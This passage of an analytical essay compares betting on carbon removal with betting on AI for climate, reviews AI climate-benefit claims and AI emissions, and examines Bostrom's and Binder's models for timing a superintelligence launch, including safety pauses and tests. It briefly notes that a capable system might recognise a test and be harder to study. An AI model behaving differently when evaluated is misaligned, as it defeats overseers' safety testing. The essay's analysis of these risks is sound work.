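Anderson and Peters were warning of mitigation deterrence. Some researchers call it moral hazard, by analogy with a homeowner who grows careless about fire after buying insurance. Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* and found that researchers commonly recognise the effect in modelled scenarios. Researchers disagree about the effect in the real world, and their conclusions depend largely on whether they study individuals or institutions.

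Experiments on individuals mostly find that learning about carbon removal has little or no effect on support for cutting emissions. The best-known evidence of an effect comes from *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 984 American adults online. Reading about some kinds of removal made climate change seem less threatening to participants, which in turn lowered their support for policies to cut emissions. In two later experiments, Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2022) mostly found no effect, with mixed signs of a very small one in the first.

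Much of the other research concerns reflecting sunlight, which might tempt people more because it could cool the planet quickly. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports the most careful of these experiments, with 2,284 Americans in the final sample. One group read about reflecting sunlight, another about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants earned up to 30 pence in a quiz and could keep it or give it to a climate charity or other charities. The researchers also recorded clicks on a climate petition, support for a carbon tax and intentions to cut personal emissions.

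They found no significant effect on any of these measures. Among those who had read about reflecting sunlight, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who had read about cutting emissions and 14.8% of those who had read about racism. Average support for a carbon tax was 3.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.81 and 3.80 in the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

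Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out. They concluded that every standardised effect lay within ±0.075, meaning that the chance of giving to the climate charity changed by less than five percentage points. This is strong evidence against a large effect, but when only about 15% of people give, a fall of four points would still lose the charity about a quarter of its donors.

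In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner (2024) ran their test on Facebook rather than in a survey panel. They showed messages to about 340,000 people and measured whether the messages led them to support a large American environmental charity. Mentioning carbon removal or reflecting sunlight mostly made no difference compared with ordinary climate messages. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme presentations of the technology. This matters for AI because its prominent promoters do not always present it in a balanced way.

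Still, members of the public do not write carbon budgets, and reading a paragraph is unlike running a ministry under pressure from farmers and oil companies. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe an earlier experiment, a climate disaster game, in which players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers expected at least some from them. So policymakers' expectations might affect policy even when public attitudes do not change.

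The evidence on institutions comes mainly from case studies. *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, collects several, all from Europe. In Denmark, officials and industry gave biochar, a charcoal that farmers can mix into soil, a surprisingly large role in climate policy, which helped justify keeping industrial farming with large numbers of animals. European Union rules let countries count some removals by forests and land against emissions from transport and other sectors. Petrochemical companies presented captured carbon as a future raw material for plastics, which spared them from planning to use less oil.

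These cases show how the expectation enters decisions, which the survey experiments can't do, but they don't measure how much higher emissions were as a result. Without biochar, a Danish government might have confronted the farmers, or it might have found another reason not to. Markusson and colleagues often describe what they found as potential deterrence or a risk of it, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that. The expectation probably has little or no effect on ordinary readers, but it plausibly affects policy by an unknown amount.

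Research can also lower expectations of a technology. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an essay in favour of such research, describes the excitement about fertilising the ocean with iron so that it would absorb more CO₂. Critics feared that field experiments would be a slippery slope. Instead, more than a dozen experiments cast doubt on whether the method worked, and policymakers turned to other options. One favourable example from an advocate doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that researching a solution can reduce reliance on it.

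Governments can also separate emission cuts from carbon removal by law. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, recommend separate mandates for emission cuts and near-term removals, so that a country couldn't use promised removals to excuse missed cuts. Without such a rule, saying "we need to do both" may mean little. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026) argues that people who call for both often don't explain how to achieve it, and so do little to prevent the prospect of removals from delaying cuts.

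### The substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

In the ozone case, governments imposed limits before industry had finished developing the technology to meet them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Several countries banned most CFC sprays within a few years, which was fairly easy because other propellants already existed. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and electronics cleaning.

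DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s and cut the work back around 1980, when further American regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, and nobody had a reason to buy them. In 1986 the company said it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market. The next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. They later tightened this to a nearly complete phase-out by 1996. Chemical companies brought new refrigerants to market within a few years, and some electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them.

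So the technology was developed mostly in response to regulation, but chemists already knew of promising compounds, and the negotiators had some reason to think the industry could comply. The negotiators began with a partial cut, gave poorer countries more time and allowed exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Many of the new refrigerants were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

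The negotiators were also, in a sense, counting on future technology, but they arranged for manufacturers and their customers to bear the loss if it failed. If the substitutes had come late, those groups would have faced shortages and higher prices while the limits went on protecting the ozone layer. With carbon removal, the people who emitted the CO₂ have already benefited, and others live with the warming if the technology comes late.

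### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Schmidt's bet on AI resembles the bet on carbon removal in the way that worried Anderson and Peters. People who never agreed to either bet would bear much of the loss if it failed. The CCS-ready power station is a warning of how a company can use a vague promise to justify building a plant that emits CO₂ for decades.

AI is progressing much faster, however, and the disappointing record of CCS is poor evidence that AI will disappoint in the same way. AI companies have paying customers and enormous investment, while newer kinds of carbon removal have one dominant buyer. But customers who pay for AI may not pay for the remedies it invents. If an AI system designed an excellent machine for removing CO₂, somebody would still have to buy it, and a shortage of buyers is already one of the main obstacles to carbon removal.

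A failing bet on AI is also harder to detect. Edwards and colleagues can count the tonnes removed and report that removal is behind schedule. Someone who expects AI to "solve" climate change, without saying how or by when, has given nobody a figure to check, so they can go on expecting it indefinitely.

The comparison is weakest for the dangers of AI itself. Faster AI development can bring the danger closer as well as the remedy, whereas work on carbon removal does not normally bring a climate catastrophe closer. An overshoot of CO₂ would also leave people alive to repair some of the damage, while a sufficiently bad failure of alignment might leave no one to do so.

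The ozone treaty is a better model for this case, though an imperfect one. Governments could forbid companies to run the most dangerous AI systems until the companies had shown they could control them, which would give the companies a strong commercial reason to learn how. Regulators would have a harder job than the ozone negotiators did, because there is no agreed test for alignment, whereas gases can be measured, and no company can say it will have a solution in five years. But if no solution were ever found and governments could enforce the rule, only the companies and their customers would lose out, because they would go without the product.

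## What AI has done and is promised to do for the climate

In September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay about a future of "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy". He expected triumphs such as a space colony and "fixing the climate" (Elsayed-Ali, 2025). A month later Schmidt said he would rather bet on AI than constrain it, and in September 2026 Huang told Klein to lean into AI. The three men expect AI to help in different ways, and they would leave different things undone in the meantime.

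### Altman, Schmidt and Huang

Altman's remark, taken alone, expresses a hope, since he does not suggest dropping any climate measure. It is also slightly circular, because abundant energy is one of the two things supposed to make the fix possible, and abundant clean energy would solve much of the climate problem without further help from AI. According to Fortune (2025), Altman called an energy breakthrough essential for AI's future and invested in Helion, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion.

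Schmidt's bet is the clearest case of reliance on future AI, and his other remarks show that he had considered the alternative. ITPro reports that he expected companies to use energy more efficiently to avoid large power bills. But he thought AI's energy needs would far outweigh those savings, and TechSpot quotes him as saying "we're not going to get there through conservation". He may be right that saving energy won't be enough, but it can still be worth doing, just as the official's drains were worth building even though they weren't enough either.

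In July 2025 Schmidt told an interviewer, "We don't know what AI will deliver", and concluded that the country should plan for more energy. It can be sensible to bet on something uncertain, but preferring the bet to a constraint requires some idea of the odds, which Schmidt has not offered.

Huang expects AI to help the climate mainly by buying energy. In *黄仁勋最新访谈*, 冷眸's (2026) Chinese account of the interview, he argues that data centres will need so much power that they will speed up investment in sustainable energy. He doesn't mind which kind of energy prevails. In Jacobin, Gordon compares this to the early climate economics of William Nordhaus, whose models discounted the future so heavily that much of the damage could be left to richer future generations.

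Huang also compared AI to surgery, in which a doctor has to hurt patients to save them. The pain he expects is a few more years of fossil fuels, after which he hopes the world can switch to sustainable energy, according to Multiplayer.it's Italian report *Jensen Huang*. He also thinks energy use is no reason to slow AI down. Data centres could be built more slowly, but he would forgo that because he expects AI to bring the cleaner energy later, so he is relying at least partly on AI.

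### Google's 5 to 10%

None of the three gave a number that anyone could check, but Google did, claiming that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030 if people scaled up applications that already worked. The company compared this to the European Union's annual emissions.

In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the clean-energy analyst Ketan Joshi traced the citations to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated the range from its "experience with clients". Published papers and Fortune had repeated the figure, and Google was still using it in April 2025 in policy recommendations for the European Union.

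Even if a consultancy knows very well what its clients saved, it can't assume that global emissions would fall by the same percentage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cut the clients' emissions by 10%, that organisations similar enough to make the same saving produce 40% of global emissions, and that a quarter of them adopt the tools by 2030. The global cut is then 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1%. Companies that pay for advice on emissions also probably have more to gain from it than the average company, and BCG had a commercial reason to describe the results favourably.

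The 5 to 10% figure was a guess about adoption, although Google introduced it with the words "research shows". This doesn't prove that 5 to 10% is impossible.

### What the IEA and Stern assume

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a more careful estimate in *Energy and AI* in April 2025. In its Widespread Adoption Case, existing AI applications spread through industry, transport and buildings, and could cut emissions in 2035 by about 1.4 Gt of CO₂, or around 5% of emissions from energy. The estimate leaves out any scientific breakthroughs, so it may be too low in that respect.

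The case describes what would happen if companies and households adopted the tools, without predicting that they will. The agency warned that nothing then under way would ensure such adoption, and that without the right conditions the total effect could be marginal. It listed obstacles such as missing data, a shortage of skills and unhelpful regulation. It also allowed for *rebound effects*, which occur when people respond to a saving by using more. For example, if self-driving cars made journeys cheaper and more pleasant, some people would stop taking the bus.

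The 1.4 Gt is about four times the data centre emissions in the agency's central projection for 2035. If the tools achieved a quarter of the assumed savings, they would roughly offset the emissions of the world's data centres, with no further benefit to the climate. Much of the estimated benefit therefore depends on people using the tools.

Nicholas Stern, the economist who led a British review of climate economics, published a larger estimate with colleagues in 2025. They concluded that AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year by 2035, while its own electricity use would add 0.4 to 1.6 Gt. The cut is roughly 6 to 10% of current global emissions. Joshi gives their result as a 36% reduction in "measured global emissions", but that percentage can't refer to the world's total.

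Up to 3 Gt of Stern's savings would come from meat and dairy. AI would help companies develop better and cheaper substitutes, and people would switch to them. An AI system may well be able to suggest a better recipe for a plant-based burger, but the savings also require several hundred million people to eat less beef within ten years, which depends on taste, prices and farm politics.

Companies cite both estimates in their own defence. Amy Luers, who heads sustainability science at Microsoft, used them in a comment in *Nature* arguing that AI would bring a net benefit and speed up progress towards climate goals. Employees of Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the IEA's report. Their knowledge of the technology makes them appropriate reviewers, but because of these overlaps, the same conclusion in several of these sources is not separate evidence each time.

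### Joshi's review of 154 claims

Joshi also examined the examples people give to argue that AI is good for the climate. Six advocacy organisations and networks supported the work, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth U.S. and the Green Web Foundation (Joshi 2026, *NEW REPORT*). All six want less fossil fuel use or a cleaner internet, so they had a side in the dispute before he began.

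He chose eight prominent sources: four from Microsoft, one from Google, two chapters of the IEA's report, and the paper by Stern and colleagues. In September and October 2025 he extracted 154 claims that some use of AI cuts emissions, and recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence cited for each.

| Strongest evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic research | 26% |
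| A company's website or report | 29% |
| News media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Some of the citations were very weak. The IEA's report claimed that AI could prevent up to half of building material waste, and cited the website of a company that sells construction estimates. The source for a claim that the cruise operator Carnival had cut its fuel use by 5% was a maritime website that named no human authors.

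Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), a press release from one of the review's supporters, announced that 74% of the claims were "unproven". That goes beyond the review, in which Joshi found that 74% of the claims cited either no source or something other than published academic research. A company can measure a real saving without publishing a paper about it, and a published paper may report only a simulation. Joshi writes that many of the examples include measured real-world reductions, and that his results do not suggest AI will bring no climate benefits.

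He also found that 150 of the 154 claims (97%) concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as programs that forecast wind or find trees in satellite pictures. The other four, all from a 2023 Microsoft publication, concerned *consumer generative AI*, meaning general chatbots and similar tools that produce text, images or video for the public. One was that an AI assistant helped programmers write code up to 55% faster, which might help the climate if they were working on climate projects.

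The 97% is a little less striking because Joshi counted narrow generative systems as traditional, including a chatbot trained only on reports by the United Nations' climate panel and a system that proposes new chemical structures. He also counted 17 claims whose type was unclear as traditional, after satisfying himself that none involved a consumer chatbot. The pattern would still hold if some claims were reclassified, and it matters because the two kinds of AI use very different amounts of energy. Joshi cites scenarios from Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, in which generative AI uses six to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

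Joshi did not test the models behind the IEA's and Stern's totals. He argues that weak examples cast doubt on the totals. This is reasonable where a total was built from those examples, but we cannot tell from his percentages how wrong a total is.

### What AI emits now

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and since 2017 their consumption has grown four times as fast as total electricity use. The IEA expects it to double by 2030. The agency estimated that AI accounted for roughly 15% of data centres' consumption, but warned that this figure was very uncertain. It expects the type of computer most closely associated with AI to cause about half of the growth.

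The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI caused between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions in 2025, which is at most around 0.2% of global emissions. The range is wide because companies do not publish what their AI uses. Google has shown that it can estimate the emissions of a single chatbot query, and Joshi reasonably infers that it could also publish an approximate total.

Google and Microsoft report their overall emissions, and both had promised to cut them by about half by 2030. In February 2025, Elsayed-Ali wrote that Google's emissions had risen 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's 29% since 2020. In their reports later that year, the companies gave increases of 51% for Google and 23% for Microsoft.

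These totals already include some favourable accounting. A company may run a data centre on a grid that burns gas, buy certificates from a wind farm elsewhere, and report lower emissions. Joshi therefore plotted the figures for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon with and without these adjustments, and found that most were moving away from their targets either way.

Data centres also affect the climate decisions of power companies and governments. American power companies have named them as a reason for missing climate targets and keeping coal plants open, and Duke Energy plans to run several of its coal plants in the Carolinas into the late 2030s. Australia's Climate Change Authority recommended weaker targets for 2035 partly because of data centres. The coal plants stay open because customers want the electricity, and they would do so even if nobody had ever claimed that AI would help the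 climate. None of this is therefore mitigation deterrence, the effect researchers looked for with carbon removal. The claim that AI will help the climate matters earlier, if it persuades governments to approve data centres that they would otherwise have refused or made conditional on new clean power.

The way data centres get their power also poses a difficulty for Huang's argument. Data centres can pay for new wind and solar farms, and some do. But developers have also turned to gas plants at sites for Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and data centres compete for batteries, turbines and grid connections that could have served homes and electric cars. A gas plant built to meet demand over the next few years can easily run for 30. For Huang's prediction to come true, data centres would have to lead to more clean generation than they use, and the owners of the gas plants would have to close them early.

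### From a picture of a roof to a tonne of CO₂

Google's Solar API illustrates the gap between an AI system's output and a cut in emissions. The tool analyses overhead images of buildings to estimate how much solar power a roof could produce. Google said in its 2025 environmental report that the tool would "help enable partners" to cut emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024, while running it produced about 1,000 tonnes.

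For the roof of an ordinary house, the steps go roughly like this.

1. *The model estimates what the roof could produce.* This takes very little time, and saves an installer a visit.
2. *The owner decides to buy.* She needs savings or a loan, and has to expect to stay in the house long enough to benefit. If she rents, the decision belongs to her landlord.
3. *The authorities and the grid company approve.* In some places this takes a day, and in others it takes months.
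4. *A crew installs the panels.* Somebody has to train the crew and make the panels.
5. *The panels replace other electricity.* They save a lot of CO₂ if a coal plant runs less as a result, and hardly any if the grid is already clean.

The AI does nearly all its work at the first step, supplying missing information that an installer could get with a ladder and a tape measure. Most of the delay comes from money and permission at the second and third steps. Other software might shorten the paperwork, but it cannot make a council want solar panels or a bank lend to someone with a poor credit record.

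Joshi found in the footnotes that Google's figure of 6 million tonnes covers all the emissions avoided by the solar installations, so it includes savings from panels that people would have bought anyway. The tool's own effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If it caused one in 20 of the installations, it saved 300,000 tonnes. If it only spared installers some visits, it saved close to nothing beyond the emissions from the petrol for those trips.

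The same numbers are also a good argument for the tool. Running it caused only 1,000 tonnes of emissions, so it offset them if it was responsible for one installation in 6,000, assuming the installations are of similar size, and it very probably was. Small, specialised systems like this one can be well worth having even when their makers exaggerate what they do, but their benefits are not evidence of whether a chatbot is worth the electricity it uses.

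Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle for some other technologies. Nobody yet knows how to build a commercial fusion plant, and a cheap battery without scarce metals would need chemistry that may not have been worked out. An AI system that solved either problem would remove a barrier. The later steps would still take longer than they do for a roof, because a new battery has to pass years of testing and then somebody has to finance a factory.

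### The best case for the bet

AI's present emissions are small compared with what it might save. The top of de Vries-Gao's range for AI's 2025 emissions is 80 million tonnes, which AI would offset by cutting the world's emissions by 0.2%. In the IEA's case, AI would save about 17 times as much without any new discovery. Even someone who distrusts that estimate could think a 0.2% cut achievable.

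Energy research might add far more. Suppose AI could eventually help to produce a technology that cuts emissions by 2 Gt a year, and that building data centres more slowly would avoid 80 million tonnes of emissions but delay the technology by a year. If AI were certain to succeed, the delay would add 25 times the emissions that slower building avoided. Counting expected tonnes, not slowing down is the better choice if the chance of success is above 4%, but at 1% slower building is clearly better. These numbers are invented, but they show why an intelligent person could agree with Schmidt. They also show that he would have to defend a probability of success, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

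Critics answer that this weighs the emissions of one technology against the benefits of another. David Rolnick, a co-founder of the research group Climate Change AI, says that the systems useful for climate work are mostly not the energy-hungry ones, and that people can have the climate benefits without the heavy energy use. He is clearly right about forecasting wind and assessing roofs, which account for most of the benefits companies have claimed so far.

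Joshi's argument is weaker on future research. The systems most likely to make a surprising discovery in chemistry or physics may be the large general ones, which the public's chatbot subscriptions help to pay for. His review can't settle this, because it covers claims made between 2023 and 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. It would be a mistake to conclude from four claims in 154 that general AI will never help, or to count a discovery before anyone has made it.

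Even if the bet on future AI is a good one, it doesn't justify all of AI's emissions. A company that believes its systems will transform energy research can still pay for new clean power to run them, and wait for that power if it takes longer to build than a gas turbine. How long a wait is reasonable depends on the unknown probability that the bet succeeds.

### What someone would have to measure

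Much of this disagreement continues because nobody has collected fairly ordinary data. Companies could publish the electricity use and emissions of their AI separately from the rest of their computing, and say how much goes to chatbots, video and scientific research. They could base these figures on the grids their data centres actually use, before subtracting any renewable energy certificates. If energy research used 1% of the electricity, for example, the prospect of fusion power would be a weak justification for the other 99%.

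Measuring the benefits is harder, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A company could offer a tool like Google's in some randomly chosen towns a year before the others, then count solar installations in both groups. A grid operator could alternate weekly between an AI forecast and its old method and compare how much fuel its plants burned. Such tests would detect most failures of adoption, which the large estimates leave out, and some of the rebound effects if they ran long enough.

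Neither method works for a breakthrough, because researchers can't compare the world that has it with one that doesn't. The best substitute is to record how long each step takes. If AI systems began to find promising battery materials ten times as fast and the number of new batteries on sale did not change, researchers would know that testing or finance was causing the delay, and governments could spend their money there.

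To find out whether anyone is relying on AI to cut emissions, one would have to look at plans. A government that approves a gas plant for a data centre could state how much it expects AI to cut emissions, by what date, and what it will do if the cuts do not happen. If officials had no fallback, that would suggest the plan relies on AI, and they would know this before the plant was built.

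## Superintelligence as protection against other catastrophes

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that an aligned superintelligence could help to prevent pandemics, wars and most other disasters, so a civilisation that reached it safely would have dealt with nearly all its great dangers at once. If they are right, someone who worries mainly about nuclear war or engineered diseases still has a strong reason to care whether the first superintelligence is safe.

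Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest alignment researchers, described AI as both a possible source of global catastrophe and a possible protection against it in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that, other things being equal, superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology because it can then help people handle nanotechnology's dangers. In the opposite order, people would face those dangers without help, and then face those of superintelligence as well. However, hurrying to build superintelligence leaves less time to make it safe.

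The risk researcher Seth Baum calls this kind of choice the "great downside dilemma". People must decide whether to use a technology that could greatly improve their lives but could also fail so badly that civilisation would not survive. Baum's examples include AGI and reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. He cites the first nuclear test as a precedent, because physicists had considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He thinks the right choice depends on how likely the failure is and how bad life would be without the technology. People can also wait and use the technology later, when it may be safer.

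### When to launch

Binder's model works out how long to wait. Suppose humanity runs a constant background risk of λ a year. Launching a superintelligence after *t* years causes an existential catastrophe with probability x(t), the transition risk. If the launch goes well, the background risk disappears for good. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, so its chance of success is

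P(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − x(t)).

Binder assumes that safety research lowers the transition risk at a steady proportional rate δ, so that x(t) = x₀e^(−δt). One more year of waiting then reduces the transition risk by about δx. It also exposes humanity to a further chance λ of catastrophe, but that only changes the outcome if the launch would have gone well, so the loss is about λ(1 − x). Waiting is worthwhile as long as δx is larger than λ(1 − x). The best moment to launch comes when the two are equal, which gives

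x* = λ / (λ + δ).

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that falls by 10% a year, x* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the transition risk starts at 20%, the transition should therefore wait about 30 years, until the risk falls to x*. If the background risk is 1% a year, x* rises to about 9% and the wait falls to about eight years.

| Wait before launch | Chance of success, background risk 0.1% a year | Chance of success, background risk 1% a year |
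|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 8 years | 90% | 84% |
| 30 years | 96% | 73% |
| 60 years | 94% | 55% |

If the background risk is low, waiting twice as long as necessary does little harm, while launching at once is a serious mistake. If the risk is high, a 30-year wait is worse than no wait. Nobody knows whether the risk is low or high. For someone who thinks the two are equally likely, eight years is the best wait in the table.

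Governments may accept more transition risk than is good for humanity. Binder's example is a government threatened by nuclear war, which uses a higher λ because it cares about its own survival. If it put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, it would launch superintelligence at a transition risk of 9%, even if the right limit for everyone else was 1%.

The model also gives a reason to act on other dangers now. If vaccines, arms control and similar measures cut the background risk from 1% to 0.5% a year, the best wait lengthens from eight years to 14, the acceptable transition risk falls from 9% to 5%, and the overall chance of success rises from 84% to 89%. A government that neglected those measures because it expected superintelligence to make them unnecessary would leave alignment researchers with less time.

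Binder assumes that attempts to build a superintelligence always succeed. He says this assumption matters less than it seems, because if failure does little harm, the chance of failure does not change whether the attempt is worth making. But failure is harmful if the attempt used up money that would have paid for the vaccines, or persuaded a government that it could do without them.

### Forty years or 1,400

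The background risk in Binder's model is the risk to humanity as a whole. Bostrom, in his 2026 paper on timing, also counts ordinary deaths. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would lead to treatments that keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching immediately would kill everyone with probability x, it still gives people longer lives on average than never launching, provided that

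(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom has told a critic that the 97% figure means only that life expectancy would be higher at risks up to that level under the model's assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The comparison ignores how the gains and losses are distributed, treats the thousandth extra year of life as worth as much as the first, and leaves out the option of waiting.

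When Bostrom adds that option, his formula for the best moment to launch is nearly the same as Binder's. The acceptable transition risk is

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ),

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance afterwards. With m₀ at 2.5%, m₁ at 0.07% and safety progress of 10% a year, it comes to about 19%. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone should therefore wait eight months, whereas Binder's model with a background risk of 0.1% recommended about 30 years.

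The two answers differ because Binder and Bostrom count different losses. In Binder's model, a year's delay carries a 0.1% chance that humanity is destroyed, and deaths from old age in the meantime don't count. In Bostrom's model, a year's delay means about 2.5% of people die before the treatments arrive, and human extinction is only as bad as the deaths of everyone now living.

Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

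| Assumption added | 20% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 1% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | No wait | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

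When safety research makes little progress, launching at once can be the best choice in the model even though the risk is 50%, because people die during the wait and the launch hardly gets safer. With a modest discount rate, the best choice becomes a 29-year wait. When research makes good progress, the discount rate changes the best launch date much less. How people value the distant future therefore matters most to the case for an early launch when alignment is going badly, which is also when a mistaken launch is most likely to kill everyone.

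### The pause before deployment

Assuming a constant rate of safety progress simplifies the mathematics, but Bostrom doubts it is realistic. Until AGI exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the real system, test it in confinement and use it to help with research. He expects this to produce a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall".

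In his illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, then at 25% a year for another year. By then it has almost halved. After that it falls by 5 or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on.

If AGI were available today and had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best choice under the model with the slower of those middle rates would be to pause for 1.3 years, by which time the risk would be about 10%. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause would also be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would be about 26%. With an initial risk of 1%, it would be best not to pause. If developers could also choose when AGI arrived, the best choice under the model would often be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying towards AGI and then pausing before launch, because research goes faster once they have the real system.

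The windfall is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from its predecessors. But the 70% and the 25% are assumptions, and the recommended pause often ends exactly when an assumed burst ends. A system capable enough to recognise a test might also be harder to study than earlier, weaker ones, so researchers could learn less during the pause than they expected and might not realise it.

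Bostrom deals with part of this difficulty by adding safety tests to his model, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The developers launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. In one version, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about five years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and slightly raise the risk. He stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. In his model, a dangerous system cannot behave well in order to pass.

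A pause also requires someone who is able to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, which requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would require competitors to agree or a government to intervene.

He lists many ways a broader pause could go wrong. People might pause too early and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to military projects or less careful countries. Computing hardware might improve during the pause, leading to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended, and a temporary ban might become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but the paper does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. The models in which short pauses come out best do not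 include these risks, so they cannot be used to judge whether attempting a pause would be better than not attempting one.

### Whose lives, and who decides

Bostrom became known partly for arguing that preventing extinction is extremely important because an enormous number of people might live in the future. Many of his readers were therefore surprised by a paper that leaves those people out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would suit people who cared only about those now alive. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for which analysis he publishes first, especially when there may not be time to publish another.

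In reply to similar criticism from other readers, Bostrom says that the view he analyses is not the one he holds, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible and complicated view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He adds that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries. Analysing one consideration at a time is reasonable, and he states this limit in the paper's title, introduction and conclusion.

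One reader tested how much Bostrom's result depends on leaving out future generations. He reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait grew from eight months to 11 years. In the model, the risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and people would still expect to live about another 1,000 years, although nearly a quarter of those now alive would die during the wait. A fairly small concern for later generations is therefore enough to overturn the advice to hurry.

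The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, objects that it does not represent the wishes of even the people it counts. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, he says, and may want to live in a world they understand. He also thinks the surgery analogy hides the question of who decides, since the paper in effect lets a planner choose when the patient has the operation. Bostrom answers that love for one's children favours a later launch and love for one's parents an earlier one. He also says that working out the consequences of a choice can help whoever makes it, but does not settle who that should be.

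Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He considers unanimous consent too much to ask, because requiring it would amount to a ban. Surgeons need consent, so this is a natural objection to the surgery analogy. A vote would still expose a minority to a risk it had rejected, and if the majority refused, people who were already dying would lose a possible cure they might have wanted. Majority approval would make the decision more legitimate, but it could not give each person a patient's right to refuse the operation.

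### Who gains, and how much

In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as a certainty that 97% of people die, and he notes that the number can stand for either. Few people would accept a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet that plan is arguably less terrible than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children and civilisation could recover. When a reader raised this, Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match. He is probably right, but if so, life expectancy cannot settle whether a launch is permissible.

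Bostrom also argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should hurry more. This argument holds only if the treatments reach them, and he leaves aside how the benefits would be distributed between countries, or between those who build the system and everyone else. One commenter on his paper fears that a few powerful people could use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude, and thinks this could be worse than extinction. Such an AI would be aligned in the usual sense, because it would do what its owners intended.

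The threshold also depends on the assumed size of the benefit. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the 97% threshold would fall to 33%. Even with only a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years, and 60 years otherwise, the average would be 194 years and the threshold 79%, so a small chance of an enormous benefit accounts for much of the result.

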